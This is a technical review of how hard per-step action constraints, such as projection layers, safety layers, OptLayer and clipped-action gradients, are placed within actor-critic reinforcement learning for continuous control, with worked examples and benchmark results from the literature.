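# Hard Action Constraints in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning: Where the Constraint Is Applied and Why It Matters

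## How an actor and a critic learn, and where a constraint can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, the system responds, a formula assigns the response a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller so that later actions get higher rewards. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's joint or the power a building's heating draws.

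Many of these systems have limits that a controller must never break. In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) trace these limits to the torque and power ratings of motors, obstacles around a robot arm, collision avoidance in vehicles and the operation of buildings. According to Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, the hardware may silently discard a joint command that changes too fast, or the command may trip the overcurrent protection or permanently damage the joint.

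The usual remedy is a safeguard, a mechanism that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before execution. A safeguard directly in front of the motor protects it whether the learning algorithm uses the action from before or after the correction, but this choice changes what the controller learns.

### The learning loop

A controller for a robot's knee joint might have to swing the knee to a target angle and hold it there. The state $s$ is the information available to the controller at one moment, namely the knee's angle, its angular velocity and the target. The action $a$ is the motor's torque, scaled so that −1 and 1 are full torque in opposite directions. After each step, the knee is in a next state $s'$ and the controller receives a reward $r$, computed with a formula the designer chose, for instance the negative of the remaining distance to the target. The policy is the rule for choosing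 an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one torque $\mu(s)$ for each state, or random, with a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ over torques.

Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the later ones. With the common value $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-function gives the expected return of a particular first action:

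$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

For the knee, $Q(s, 0.3)$ is the expected return after applying 30% torque now and then following the policy. This function is not known in advance, so an actor-critic algorithm trains two neural networks together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the policy's Q-function. One round of training goes as follows.

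1. The actor computes a torque for the current state, the algorithm adds some randomness so as to try new things, and the motor executes the result.
2. The algorithm stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps.
3. It draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and fits the critic to a target. The target is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state, $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks that keep the target from jumping about. The fit minimises the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$.
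4. It moves the actor's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q(s_n,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s_n)} \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s_n)$$

The last formula is the chain rule. Its first factor is the critic's slope, which is how much the predicted return changes when the torque changes a little. If the slope at a torque of 0.3 is +2, then raising the torque to 0.31 raises the predicted return by 0.02, and the update pushes the actor towards more torque in that state. The actor gets no other guidance, so anything that distorts the slope, or stands between it and $\theta$, distorts the policy.

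Algorithms of this kind are off-policy, so the batch in step 3 may come from much older versions of the actor. On-policy algorithms need fresh data for nearly every update, which is a serious drawback on a real machine. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without any simulation. They note that too many falls would eventually damage the robot. When an actor learns on hardware, real motors carry out even its clumsy early actions.

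### TD3 and SAC

Most work on action constraints builds on one of two algorithms from 2018. The first, TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), has a deterministic actor. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced it to correct a fault in its predecessor, DDPG. The critic's estimates always contain some error, and training moves the actor towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. These overestimates then enter the critic's next training targets, which makes the error grow.

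TD3 makes three changes. It trains two critics and builds the target from the smaller of their two estimates. It adds random noise to the next action in the target, so that the critic cannot develop narrow false peaks that the actor would then exploit. And it updates the actor, along with the slow copies, only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to settle. The target becomes

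$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s',\ \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.2),\,-0.5,\,0.5\big)$$

and the actor follows the gradient given above, computed from the first critic alone. The smoothing noise $\epsilon$ is separate from the exploration noise in step 1, for which Fujimoto and colleagues used a normal distribution with scale 0.1. Of the three changes the pair of critics seems to matter most, though not everywhere. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed it, the average return on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant fell from 4185 to 850, while on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it rose slightly.

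SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) has a random policy and pays it for staying random. Its first description, by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, dates from January 2018; the formulas here follow the December version, which dropped one of the original networks. The objective adds to each reward an entropy bonus $\alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution over actions is, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the spread is worth. In the later version the algorithm tunes $\alpha$ by itself to hold the average entropy near a chosen level. The bonus appears in the critic's target as a logarithm of the action's probability density:

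$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q'_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The actor minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

(Kasaura and colleagues print this update without the logarithm.) Both losses are still commonly used. For example, *DAMPER* (2026), a method for making policies smoother, uses them unchanged.

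SAC writes its random draw as a formula so that the gradient can pass through it. The actor network outputs a mean $m(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$. SAC then draws standard normal noise $\epsilon$, forms $z = m(s) + \sigma(s)\,\epsilon$ and squashes it to $\tanh(z)$, which lies between −1 and 1. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploration here as part of the policy, not an external noise process. The squashing changes the probability density, so the log-density needs a matching correction, and omitting it is one of the most common bugs in SAC code. Any further mapping of the action into a permitted region raises the same problem.

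### Hard limits, average limits and projection

The hyperbolic tangent already enforces the simplest kind of limit, a fixed range for each joint separately. It cannot handle limits that couple several joints or shift with the state. A cap on mechanical power does both. Power is torque times angular velocity, and one of the constraints in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark requires of a three-jointed hopping robot that

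$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \max\{w_i a_i,\ 0\} \le 10$$

where $w_i$ is the angular velocity of joint $i$. For the single knee, suppose the cap is 3. When the knee turns at velocity 2, every torque up to 1 is fine. At velocity 5, nothing above 0.6 is.

The feasible set $C(s)$ collects the actions that the limits allow in state $s$. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it in general form, with any number of inequalities and equalities:

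$$C(s) = \{a \;:\; g_i(a,s) \le 0,\ \ h_j(a,s) = 0\}$$

A hard per-step constraint requires the executed action to lie in $C(s)$ at every step, both during and after training. TD3's original recipe begins with up to 10,000 steps of purely exploratory behaviour, before the actor is used to choose actions, and the constraint applies to those steps too.

A second and older family of methods imposes a weaker constraint. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step incurs a cost $c_t$, and the policy must keep the expected total within a budget, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$. If the cost is 1 whenever the knee exceeds its power cap and the budget is 5 per episode, a policy that overloads the motor on four steps of every episode satisfies the constraint. This formulation suits wear or energy use, where harm adds up, but not a fuse, which a single overload can blow. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025)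 likewise note in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* that such methods can keep the long-term expected cost below a threshold but do not enforce a limit at every step. Liao and colleagues add that a well-known method of this family, which turns the cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight, can still violate the limit in single steps after training has converged.

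The most common way to meet a hard constraint is projection. Write $u$ for the raw action, the one the actor proposes, and $a$ for the executed action. Projection picks the feasible action closest to the proposal:

$$a = P_s(u) = \arg\min_{\tilde a \in C(s)} \lVert \tilde a - u \rVert_2$$

A feasible proposal passes through unchanged. For the knee at velocity 5, the formula is a cut-off, so a raw torque of 0.9 becomes 0.6. With two joints and the limit $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, the proposal (1.0, 0.6) exceeds the limit by 0.6, and the nearest feasible point takes 0.3 off each joint, which gives (0.7, 0.3). The proposal (0.9, 0.5) also becomes (0.7, 0.3). Action aliasing is when several raw actions lead to the same executed action like this, and so earn the same return.

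If the limits are linear in the action, computing $P_s$ means solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers. Other convex limits need a more general solver. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) assumes convexity because it also guarantees that there is only one closest point. In addition, the designer has to know $C(s)$ beforehand, and the set must never be empty. If the model behind $C(s)$ is wrong, the executed action satisfies the wrong limit.

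### Three placements

The setup so far specifies what the motor receives, but not what goes into the replay buffer or at which action the algorithm computes the critic's slope. Three combinations of these choices occur in the literature. In the table, $u'$ is the raw action that the actor (or its slow copy) computes for the next state.

| Placement | Executed | Stored in the buffer | Next action in the critic's target | Gradient that reaches the actor |
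|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in the environment | $P_s(u)$ | $u$ | $u'$ | critic's slope at $u$ |
| Constraint in the policy | $P_s(u)$ | $P_s(u)$ | $P_{s'}(u')$ | critic's slope at $P_s(u)$, times the derivative of $P_s$ |
| Mixed | $P_s(u)$ | $P_s(u)$ | $P_{s'}(u')$ | critic's slope at $u$ |

When the constraint is in the environment, the learning algorithm runs unmodified. It sends out $u$ and receives a reward and a next state, so the projection is simply part of the system's behavior as far as the algorithm is concerned. The critic estimates the return of proposed actions. For the knee, the proposals 0.7 and 0.9 have the same true value because the motor executes 0.6 in both cases, but the critic has to learn this from data.

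With the constraint in the policy, the projection is the last layer of the actor. The critic's training data contain executed actions only, and the next action in the target has to go through the projection too, a point that Markgraf and colleagues make explicitly. The actor's gradient gains a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q(s_n,a)\Big|_{a=P_{s_n}(u_n)}\ \frac{\partial P_{s_n}}{\partial u}\ \nabla_\theta u_n, \qquad u_n = \mu_\theta(s_n)$$

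The middle factor, the projection's derivative, measures how much the executed action changes when the raw action changes. For the knee, it is zero above the cap, because the motor stays at 0.6 when a raw torque of 0.9 changes slightly. Since the factors are multiplied, the learning signal is then zero too.

Mappings other than projection can also serve as the last layer. The algorithm of Liao and colleagues has the same structure but uses a smooth formula instead. It draws a latent action, maps it into the permitted range around the previous command, executes and stores the result, and sends the actor's gradient back through the map.

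The mixed placement takes its critic from the second row and its actor update from the first. It is the easiest to implement by accident, because a programmer only has to add a projection, log what the motor did and change nothing else. Kasaura and colleagues report that several earlier papers used it as their baseline. They specify that the critic trains on projected actions but say less about the next action in the target; a consistent implementation projects that one as well. The problem, shown in the last column, is that the actor update uses the critic's slope at an action outside its data. In this state, the knee's critic has data for torques up to 0.6, but the update uses its slope at 0.9. A neural network will return a number there, but that number isn't based on experience, and Kasaura and colleagues call such values ill-defined.

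The placements also differ in how much computation they need. With the constraint in the environment, training needs one projection per step of the real system. With the constraint in the policy and TD3's original batch size of 100 transitions, each critic update needs 100 projections for the targets. Every second update needs 100 more projections, with their derivatives, for the actor.

A reward penalty subtracts an amount from the reward whenever the safeguard steps in, while an actor-loss penalty adds a term to the actor's loss that grows with the violation or the size of the correction. Used alone, these penalties only discourage violations. Combined with a projection, they change what the actor learns to propose without affecting the safety of the executed action.

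### Where the noise goes

TD3 adds its exploration noise after the actor's output, so if the projection is a layer of the actor, the noise can push a feasible action past the limit. Suppose the actor network computes a knee torque of 0.55 at velocity 5, which is feasible, so the projection layer leaves it unchanged. Noise of scale 0.1 then pushes the torque above the cap of 0.6 in about 31% of draws. If the layer's output is exactly at the cap, this rises to 50%. With six joints, each at its own cap, all six draws point inwards only once in 64 times, so the robot violates at least one limit on nearly every step.

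The noise therefore has to come first and the projection last:

$$a = P_s\big(\mu(s) + \epsilon_{\text{explore}}\big), \qquad a' = P_{s'}\big(\mu'(s') + \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}\big)$$

The second formula protects the critic rather than the motor, since $a'$ is never executed. Smoothing noise can shift an action by as much as 0.5. Without the projection, a critic trained on executed actions would have to estimate values for torques far outside its data, and those estimates would enter every target. When the constraint is in the environment, exploration noise is already added before the correction, provided the buffer stores the noisy proposal rather than the clean one. Smoothing noise needs no projection in that placement, because the critic takes raw actions as input.

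SAC draws its noise inside the policy, so the projection naturally follows the draw. Projecting before sampling fails here too. Markgraf and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Chen and others that projects the mean of the distribution and then samples around it. The method has to project a second time because the samples can be infeasible.

Adding exploration noise before applying the constraint is the correct order, but it leaves little exploration when the policy proposes actions far outside the feasible set. If the raw torque is 0.9 and the cap is 0.6, noise of scale 0.1 changes the executed torque in fewer than two draws out of a thousand. The motor receives 0.6 almost every time, so the policy is safe but explores very little in that state.

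### Names that mislead

The terms used in this field are easy to misread, especially "pre" and "post". Kasaura and colleagues describe training the critic with "pre-projected" actions, meaning the raw actions before projection, but a newcomer could read this as "projected beforehand". Hung and colleagues describe the same method once as action post-processing and once as learning from pre-projected actions. Both labels are accurate, since the first describes what happens to the action and the second describes what the critic receives. The labels that Liao and colleagues use are more misleading. They call one comparison method "critic-aware" and another "constraint-unaware", but their list of settings has both critics training on pre-projected actions, and the difference between them is a penalty.

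Symbols and terms also vary between papers. In the 2026 tutorial on SAC, $u$ is the sample from the normal distribution before the hyperbolic tangent is applied. This report calls that sample $z$ and uses $u$ for the raw action, which is the output of the hyperbolic tangent. The "clipped" in TD3's clipped double Q-learning refers to value estimates, not torques. Haarnoja and colleagues use "projection" to mean fitting a whole probability distribution to a family of simpler ones.

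Below, "constraint in the environment" always refers to Kasaura's training with pre-projected actions and what Markgraf and colleagues call safe environment RL (SE-RL). "Constraint in the policy" refers to what they call safe policy RL (SP-RL) and every method that backpropagates the actor's gradient through a differentiable correction layer. "Mixed placement" refers to Kasaura's training of the critic with projected actions while leaving the actor's update unchanged. "Projection" means only replacing an action with the closest feasible one, and other ways of moving an action into the feasible set go by their own names.

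## 2015 to 2018: From limits on single actuators to projection of whole actions

Programmers had two standard ways of keeping each actuator within a fixed range before anyone designed special algorithms for action constraints. Squashing passes the actor's unbounded output $z_i$ for actuator $i$ through a hyperbolic tangent and scales the result:

$$a_i = a_i^{\max}\tanh(z_i)$$

Clipping sets any value beyond a limit to that limit. When every actuator has its own range, clipping each command separately is the same as projecting the whole action.

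Squashing and clipping pass different gradients back to the actor. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is $1-\tanh^2(z)$, which is 1 at $z=0$, about 0.01 at $z=3$ and about 0.0002 at $z=5$. An actor whose output has drifted to 5 therefore moves away from the limit very slowly, even if the critic assigns a clearly higher value to a smaller action. A clip has a slope of exactly 0 outside the range, as with the power cap on the knee. Kasaura and colleagues describe squashing as the common choice in deep reinforcement learning code, but it did badly in an early comparison.

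### Soccer and the inverting rule

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained a simulated soccer player with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. The player had to find the ball, dribble it across half a field and score on an empty goal. At each step, the actor network chose one of four moves (dash, turn, tackle or kick) and computed six parameters, which were directions between −180 and 180 degrees and powers between 0 and 100.

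Without bounds, these numbers routinely left their ranges after a few hundred updates and then headed for astronomically large values. The critic kept recommending more power, including at powers that were already too high. Hausknecht and Stone tried squashing and two changes to the gradient itself. "Zeroing" deletes the critic's gradient for a number that is already at its limit if the gradient would push it further out. "Inverting" rescales the gradient according to the room that is left:

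$$\nabla_p \leftarrow \nabla_p \cdot \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{if } \nabla_p \text{ would increase } p \\[2ex] \dfrac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the kick power is 90 in a range from 0 to 100, an upward gradient of 2 shrinks to 0.2, while a downward gradient of −2 shrinks only to −1.8. If the power has reached 120, upward gradients are multiplied by −0.2, so a gradient of 2 becomes −0.4 and lowers the power. At the limit of 100, upward gradients become zero and downward gradients keep their full strength. A saturated hyperbolic tangent would need many updates to respond to the same downward gradient.

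Hausknecht and Stone trained two agents with each remedy for 3 million updates, or about 20,000 episodes. Both agents with inverted gradients learned to score, while none of the other four reliably reached the ball. The squashed agents kept their parameters within range, but the hyperbolic tangents soon saturated, and the agents then chose the same action with the same extreme parameters at every step. Zeroing failed to enforce the limits, and the networks learned to dash with a power of 120. Hausknecht and Stone suspect that updates meant for other outputs also changed the dash power, since all the outputs share most of the network. With inverted gradients, the dash power peaked at 98.8.

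Hausknecht and Stone then trained five more agents with inverted gradients and tested all seven over 100 episodes each. They report that the best agent scored in every episode and the worst in 80%. Helios, the hand-written program that won the 2012 RoboCup simulation league, scored in 96%. A simpler learning agent with ready-made moves for dribbling and shooting scored in 81%. The seven agents were slower than Helios, taking 105 to 119 steps per goal against its 72, but their reward did little to encourage speed.

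Testing two agents per remedy on one task gives only weak evidence against squashing, and the later success of TD3 and SAC shows that saturation is a risk of the method but not the usual outcome. The inverting rule acts on the gradient during training, and a network trained with it can still output a number outside the range, so a hard limit also needs a clip before the actuator. The soccer agent became the standard baseline for tasks that combine a choice of move with continuous parameters. *Hierarchical Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2018) reports better results than this agent and criticizes it for computing the parameters without knowing which move the player will make.

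### Telling the gradient about the clip

Many algorithms draw a raw action from a normal distribution and leave the clipping to the simulator, which puts the constraint in the environment. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, showed that training this way adds avoidable noise to the gradient.

Their result concerns a different kind of gradient from the one in TD3, which follows the critic's slope. Algorithms such as TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) instead raise the probability of actions that turned out well:

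$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Q(s_n,u_n)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_n\mid s_n)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, often called the score, gives the direction to change $\theta$ to make the drawn action more likely. Suppose the knee policy from the previous section draws torques with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and the cap is also 0.6. The score for the mean is $(u-0.6)/0.1^2$, which is 2 for a draw of 0.62 and 20 for a draw of 0.8. The motor executes 0.6 both times and the return is the same, but the second draw's contribution to the gradient for the mean is ten times as large.

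Fujita and Maeda replace the score of every draw beyond a limit with the average score in that region. Let $\beta$ be the upper limit and $\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s)$ the probability of a draw below it. The return is constant above $\beta$, so the region's whole contribution to the gradient is that constant times

$$\int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,du = \nabla_\theta \int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta(u\mid s)\,du = \nabla_\theta\big(1-\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s)\big)$$

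Giving every draw above the limit the same score, $\nabla_\theta\log(1-\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s))$, yields exactly the same contribution. The lower limit works the same way. The expected gradient does not change, and the variance falls because the scores beyond the limits no longer differ from draw to draw. In the example, every draw above the cap now has a score of about 8.

The gain is largest when the policy proposes actions far outside the range. With the mean at 0.9 and the cap still at 0.6, nearly all draws produce the same torque, yet the ordinary score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10. The modified score is about 0.04 for nearly all draws, which is a fair measure of how little a small shift in the mean would change the torque.

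The modified formula is also the ordinary gradient of a different policy, which assigns a positive probability to each limit and spreads the rest over the actions between them. Fujita and Maeda call this a clipped distribution. For this family of algorithms, clipping in the environment and clipping in the policy therefore give the same gradient on average and differ only in noise. The comparison is harder for TD3 and SAC because their gradient depends on the slope of a learned critic.

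The derivation also requires that the reward depend only on the executed action. A reward penalty on the raw action breaks this condition. Fujita and Maeda handle that case by splitting the estimate, using the ordinary score for the immediate reward and the modified score for all later rewards.

They tested the change on ten simulated robots, with 50 training runs of a million steps for each combination of robot, algorithm and estimator, and compared the average return over the whole of training. By the significance values in their results table, the modified score improved PPO on seven of the ten robots and TRPO on four. (The paper's text instead gives three and seven.) On a simulated humanoid trained for ten million steps, the average rose from 3107 to 3650 with PPO and from 2744 to 3353 with TRPO. But on the task of getting the humanoid to stand up, PPO's average over ten million steps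 dropped from about 105,300 to 101,800, just short of their threshold for significance. The benefit shrinks when draws rarely leave the range or when each update averages over many draws. In a one-step toy problem, the benefit was hard to see at a batch size of 100.

The method only requires replacing one logarithm in the code, but it did not become standard. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) mentions it as one of the less frequently used modifications of PPO.

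### Limits that actuators share

The limits in Fujita and Maeda's method may change with the state, so it could handle a cap that falls as the knee turns faster. However, the draws for different actuators must be independent, and each actuator must have its own limits. A cap on total power violates the second condition because the torque left for one motor depends on what the others use.

A designer could still enforce a shared limit with squashing by giving each motor a fixed share of the total. Take two motors with commands between 0 and 1 whose sum must not exceed 1. If each motor's range ends at 0.5, the sum is always safe, but this excludes half of the feasible set, including the action (0.7, 0.3). With six motors, equal shares keep only about 1.5% of the feasible set, and no other set of fixed ranges that start at 0 keeps more. No motor could then use more than a sixth of the total,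 even with the other five idle. Clipping in sequence, where each motor's command is limited to what the earlier motors left, wastes less but makes the result depend on the order of the motors.

Projection avoids both problems because it treats the action as a whole, but it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Between September 2017 and January 2018, two groups built projection into the last layer of a policy. One group wrote down the limits by hand and solved the full problem, while the other learned the limits from data and simplified the problem enough to solve it with a short formula.

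### A safety layer with a formula

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by systems such as data centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below a threshold at all times. Operators have measurements of these quantities and old logs, but often no equation for how an action changes them.

Let $\bar c_i(s)$ be the current value of quantity $i$, such as a temperature, and $C_i$ its limit. Dalal and colleagues assume that one action changes the quantity roughly in proportion to its size:

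$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network takes the state and computes the vector $g_i(s)$, whose entries are the sensitivities of the quantity to each component of the action. The relation can therefore be nonlinear in the state, but it is linear in the action. They fit the network to single steps $(s,a,s')$ by minimising the squared error of the predicted value. The data need not come from a known controller. In their experiments, they used 1000 episodes of random actions per task.

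The layer then looks for the smallest change to the raw action $u$ that keeps every predicted value within its limit:

$$\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a\le C_i \ \text{ for all } i$$

Suppose first that there is only one limit and that $u$ violates it. The smallest correction runs perpendicular to the boundary, which means along $g$, so $a = u-\lambda g$ for some positive number $\lambda$. It also stops exactly at the boundary, where $\bar c + g^\top a = C$. Inserting the first equation into the second gives $\bar c + g^\top u - \lambda\, g^\top g = C$, and therefore

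$$\lambda = \left[\frac{\bar c(s) + g^\top u - C}{g^\top g}\right]^+, \qquad a = u-\lambda g$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. The bracket with the plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves a safe action unchanged.

For example, suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and two heaters have sensitivities $g=(2,1)$. The raw action (0.8, 0.4) would take the room to 26 degrees. The excess is 1 and $g^\top g$ is 5, so $\lambda=0.2$ and the executed action is (0.4, 0.2), which takes the room to exactly 25 degrees. The first heater's action is reduced twice as much as the second's because its sensitivity is twice as large.

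With several limits, Dalal and colleagues compute a $\lambda_i$ for each and apply only the correction with the largest. They prove that this gives the exact solution if a feasible action exists and at most one limit is active (has a positive multiplier at the optimum). Otherwise the formula can fail. For example, a ball near the corner of a box might have the velocity limits $a_1\le0.2$ and $a_2\le0.2$. For the raw action (0.8, 0.5), the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.3, so the formula corrects only the first component and returns (0.2, 0.5), which still violates the second limit.

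Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an object moving among obstacles is usually closest to one of them, and that corners caused no trouble in their tests. For other systems, they propose merging several limits into one, for example by modelling only the distance to the nearest wall. They tested this with two limits on their simplest task. Another option is to check every combination of limits that might be active, which is practical if only a few can be active together.

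### Four tasks without a recorded violation

The tests used four simulated tasks. In two, the controller sets the velocity of a ball, in one or three dimensions, to follow a target that jumps every two seconds. In the other two, it steers a spaceship by its thrusters, through a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena, and earns 1000 points only on arrival. Touching a boundary ends the episode. A moving object cannot stop at once, so the layer starts to correct actions before the object reaches the boundary. It starts 0.1 from the edge of a box of width 1 for the ball, and 0.05 from the wall for the spaceship.

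Dalal and colleagues compared DDPG with the layer, DDPG alone, and DDPG with a reward that turns strongly negative near the boundaries. For the shaped reward, they tried six widths of the penalised zone on each task and kept the best. DDPG with the layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks. With the shaped reward, a substantial share of episodes ended at a boundary whatever the width, and the results showed no pattern that would help a designer choose one.

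The layer also improved learning. On the ball tasks, the agent with the layer reached the highest return and learned fastest. On the spaceship tasks, it was the only agent that learned anything useful, and reward shaping did worse than no shaping. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the tasks. Without the layer, a spaceship that flies at random hits a wall and starts again long before it finds the only reward, whereas the layer keeps the episode going. The advantage could be much smaller on a task that has frequent rewards or continues after a violation.

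Dalal and colleagues counted zero violations in evaluation episodes, which they ran after each training episode. The random actions that supplied data for the linear model did run into the boundaries, which ended the episode. They compare this to a real plant, where a cautious backup controller takes over at a conservative threshold. The method thus avoids violations once it has a model, but acquiring the model requires either such a backup or existing logs. Unexpectedly, when they collected data by holding one random action constant for a whole episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

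On the question of placement, the paper leaves a gap. Dalal and colleagues put the layer on top of the policy network and stress that it is differentiable almost everywhere, which suggests a constraint in the policy. But they never write out the actor's update or specify which action the replay buffer stores, and they also recommend the layer for controllers that do not learn at all. Markgraf and colleagues count it among the methods that keep the gradient flowing through the correction. If the gradient does pass through, it gets multiplied by the layer's derivative, which for an active limit is

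$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

This matrix deletes the part of the critic's slope that points along $g$, a loss that other researchers diagnosed from 2019 on.

Later work kept the idea of a smallest correction under a linear model but changed other parts of the method. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, converted a budget on the total cost of an episode into a limit for each state, then applied the same formula. For random policies they project only the mean, so a sampled action can still exceed the limit. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) replaces the formula with a numerical solver because there may be no feasible action when several agents move at once. In that case the solver relaxes the limits with a penalty, so the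 method no longer guarantees zero violations. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) argues that the layer reacts only to immediate danger and replaces it with a second network, trained on long-term safety, that edits the proposed action.

Checking the combinations of active limits has become practical for fast hardware. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) correct a quadrotor's three torques to satisfy five linear limits. At most three independent limits can be active in three dimensions, which leaves 26 combinations that a graphics processor can check in parallel for thousands of simulated drones. They trained with PPO and left the learning algorithm unchanged. On the training trajectory, the average sideways error fell from 0.157 metres without the correction layer to 0.069 with it, and stayed at 0.067 when they switched the layer off after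 training. However, computing the correction exactly does not remove errors in the model behind it. When the drone started far from its path, it rolled to almost 100 degrees, past the limit of 60, even though the solver found a feasible torque at every step.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), another drone study, suggests that the layer should be applied during training as well as afterwards. The limit is an ellipse that couples the components of the drone's acceleration. A policy trained with the layer kept enough forward acceleration after the correction to get through a narrow bend.

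### OptLayer and the robot arm

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), working at IBM Research in Tokyo, wrote down their limits by hand. Their paper, *OptLayer*, first shows that penalties alone protect a robot poorly. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target next to an obstacle and varied the penalty for a collision. At 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It collected the bonus for reaching the target and sometimes hit the obstacle to start a new episode. At 1000 points, it stayed near its starting position and ignored distant targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often at 200. At every penalty level, the arm had to collide many times before it learned anything about collisions.

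OptLayer solves the projection as a quadratic program:

$$\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a-u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(s)\,a\le h(s),\quad A(s)\,a=b(s)$$

Each row of $G$ and $h$ holds one linear limit, and any number of them can be active together. The action is the change in the joint angles over one time step, and Pham and colleagues show that many practical limits are linear in it. A speed limit caps the change directly. A limit on the joint's position caps it at the angle that remains. A torque limit is linear because, for a given state, the equations of motion tie the torque to the acceleration and so to the change in angle. To avoid collisions, they limit how fast the distance $d$ to an obstacle may shrink once it is below a threshold $d_M$:

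$$\dot d \ \ge\ -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m}$$

The constant $\xi$ sets the permitted speed at the threshold. The permitted speed falls to zero at the safety distance $d_m$, and if the arm is any closer, it has to back away.

The solver improves an initial guess by solving a series of linear systems. Pham and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at ten, since about five usually suffice and a constant number allows whole batches to run in parallel. All the operations are differentiable. Dalal and colleagues object that the solver requires a lot of computation and that someone has to design the limits by hand. But OptLayer doesn't need a learned model or have to assume that only one limit is active.

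The main experiments used a UR5, a six-joint industrial arm, under 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits. Pham and colleagues trained it in simulation with TRPO and compared four ways of using the correction. In their acronyms, the first letter stands for unconstrained (U) or constrained (C) execution, and the later letters stand for predictions (P), which are the raw actions, and corrections (C), which are the executed actions.

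| Variant | Executed | Action in the update | Reward in the update | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Training time to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP | raw | raw | original | 5350 | 7 h 53 min |
| CP | corrected | raw | original | 4950 | 8 h 49 min |
| CC | corrected | corrected | original | not within 7000 | – |
| CPC | corrected | raw, then corrected in a second update | minus the violation, then original | 3250 | 5 h 48 min |

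The three variants that executed corrected actions had no collisions. The unconstrained variant learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. CP, which applies the constraint in the environment, learned about as well as the unconstrained variant. It needed fewer episodes but more time, partly because the correction takes 4 milliseconds per step and partly because its episodes never end early from a collision.

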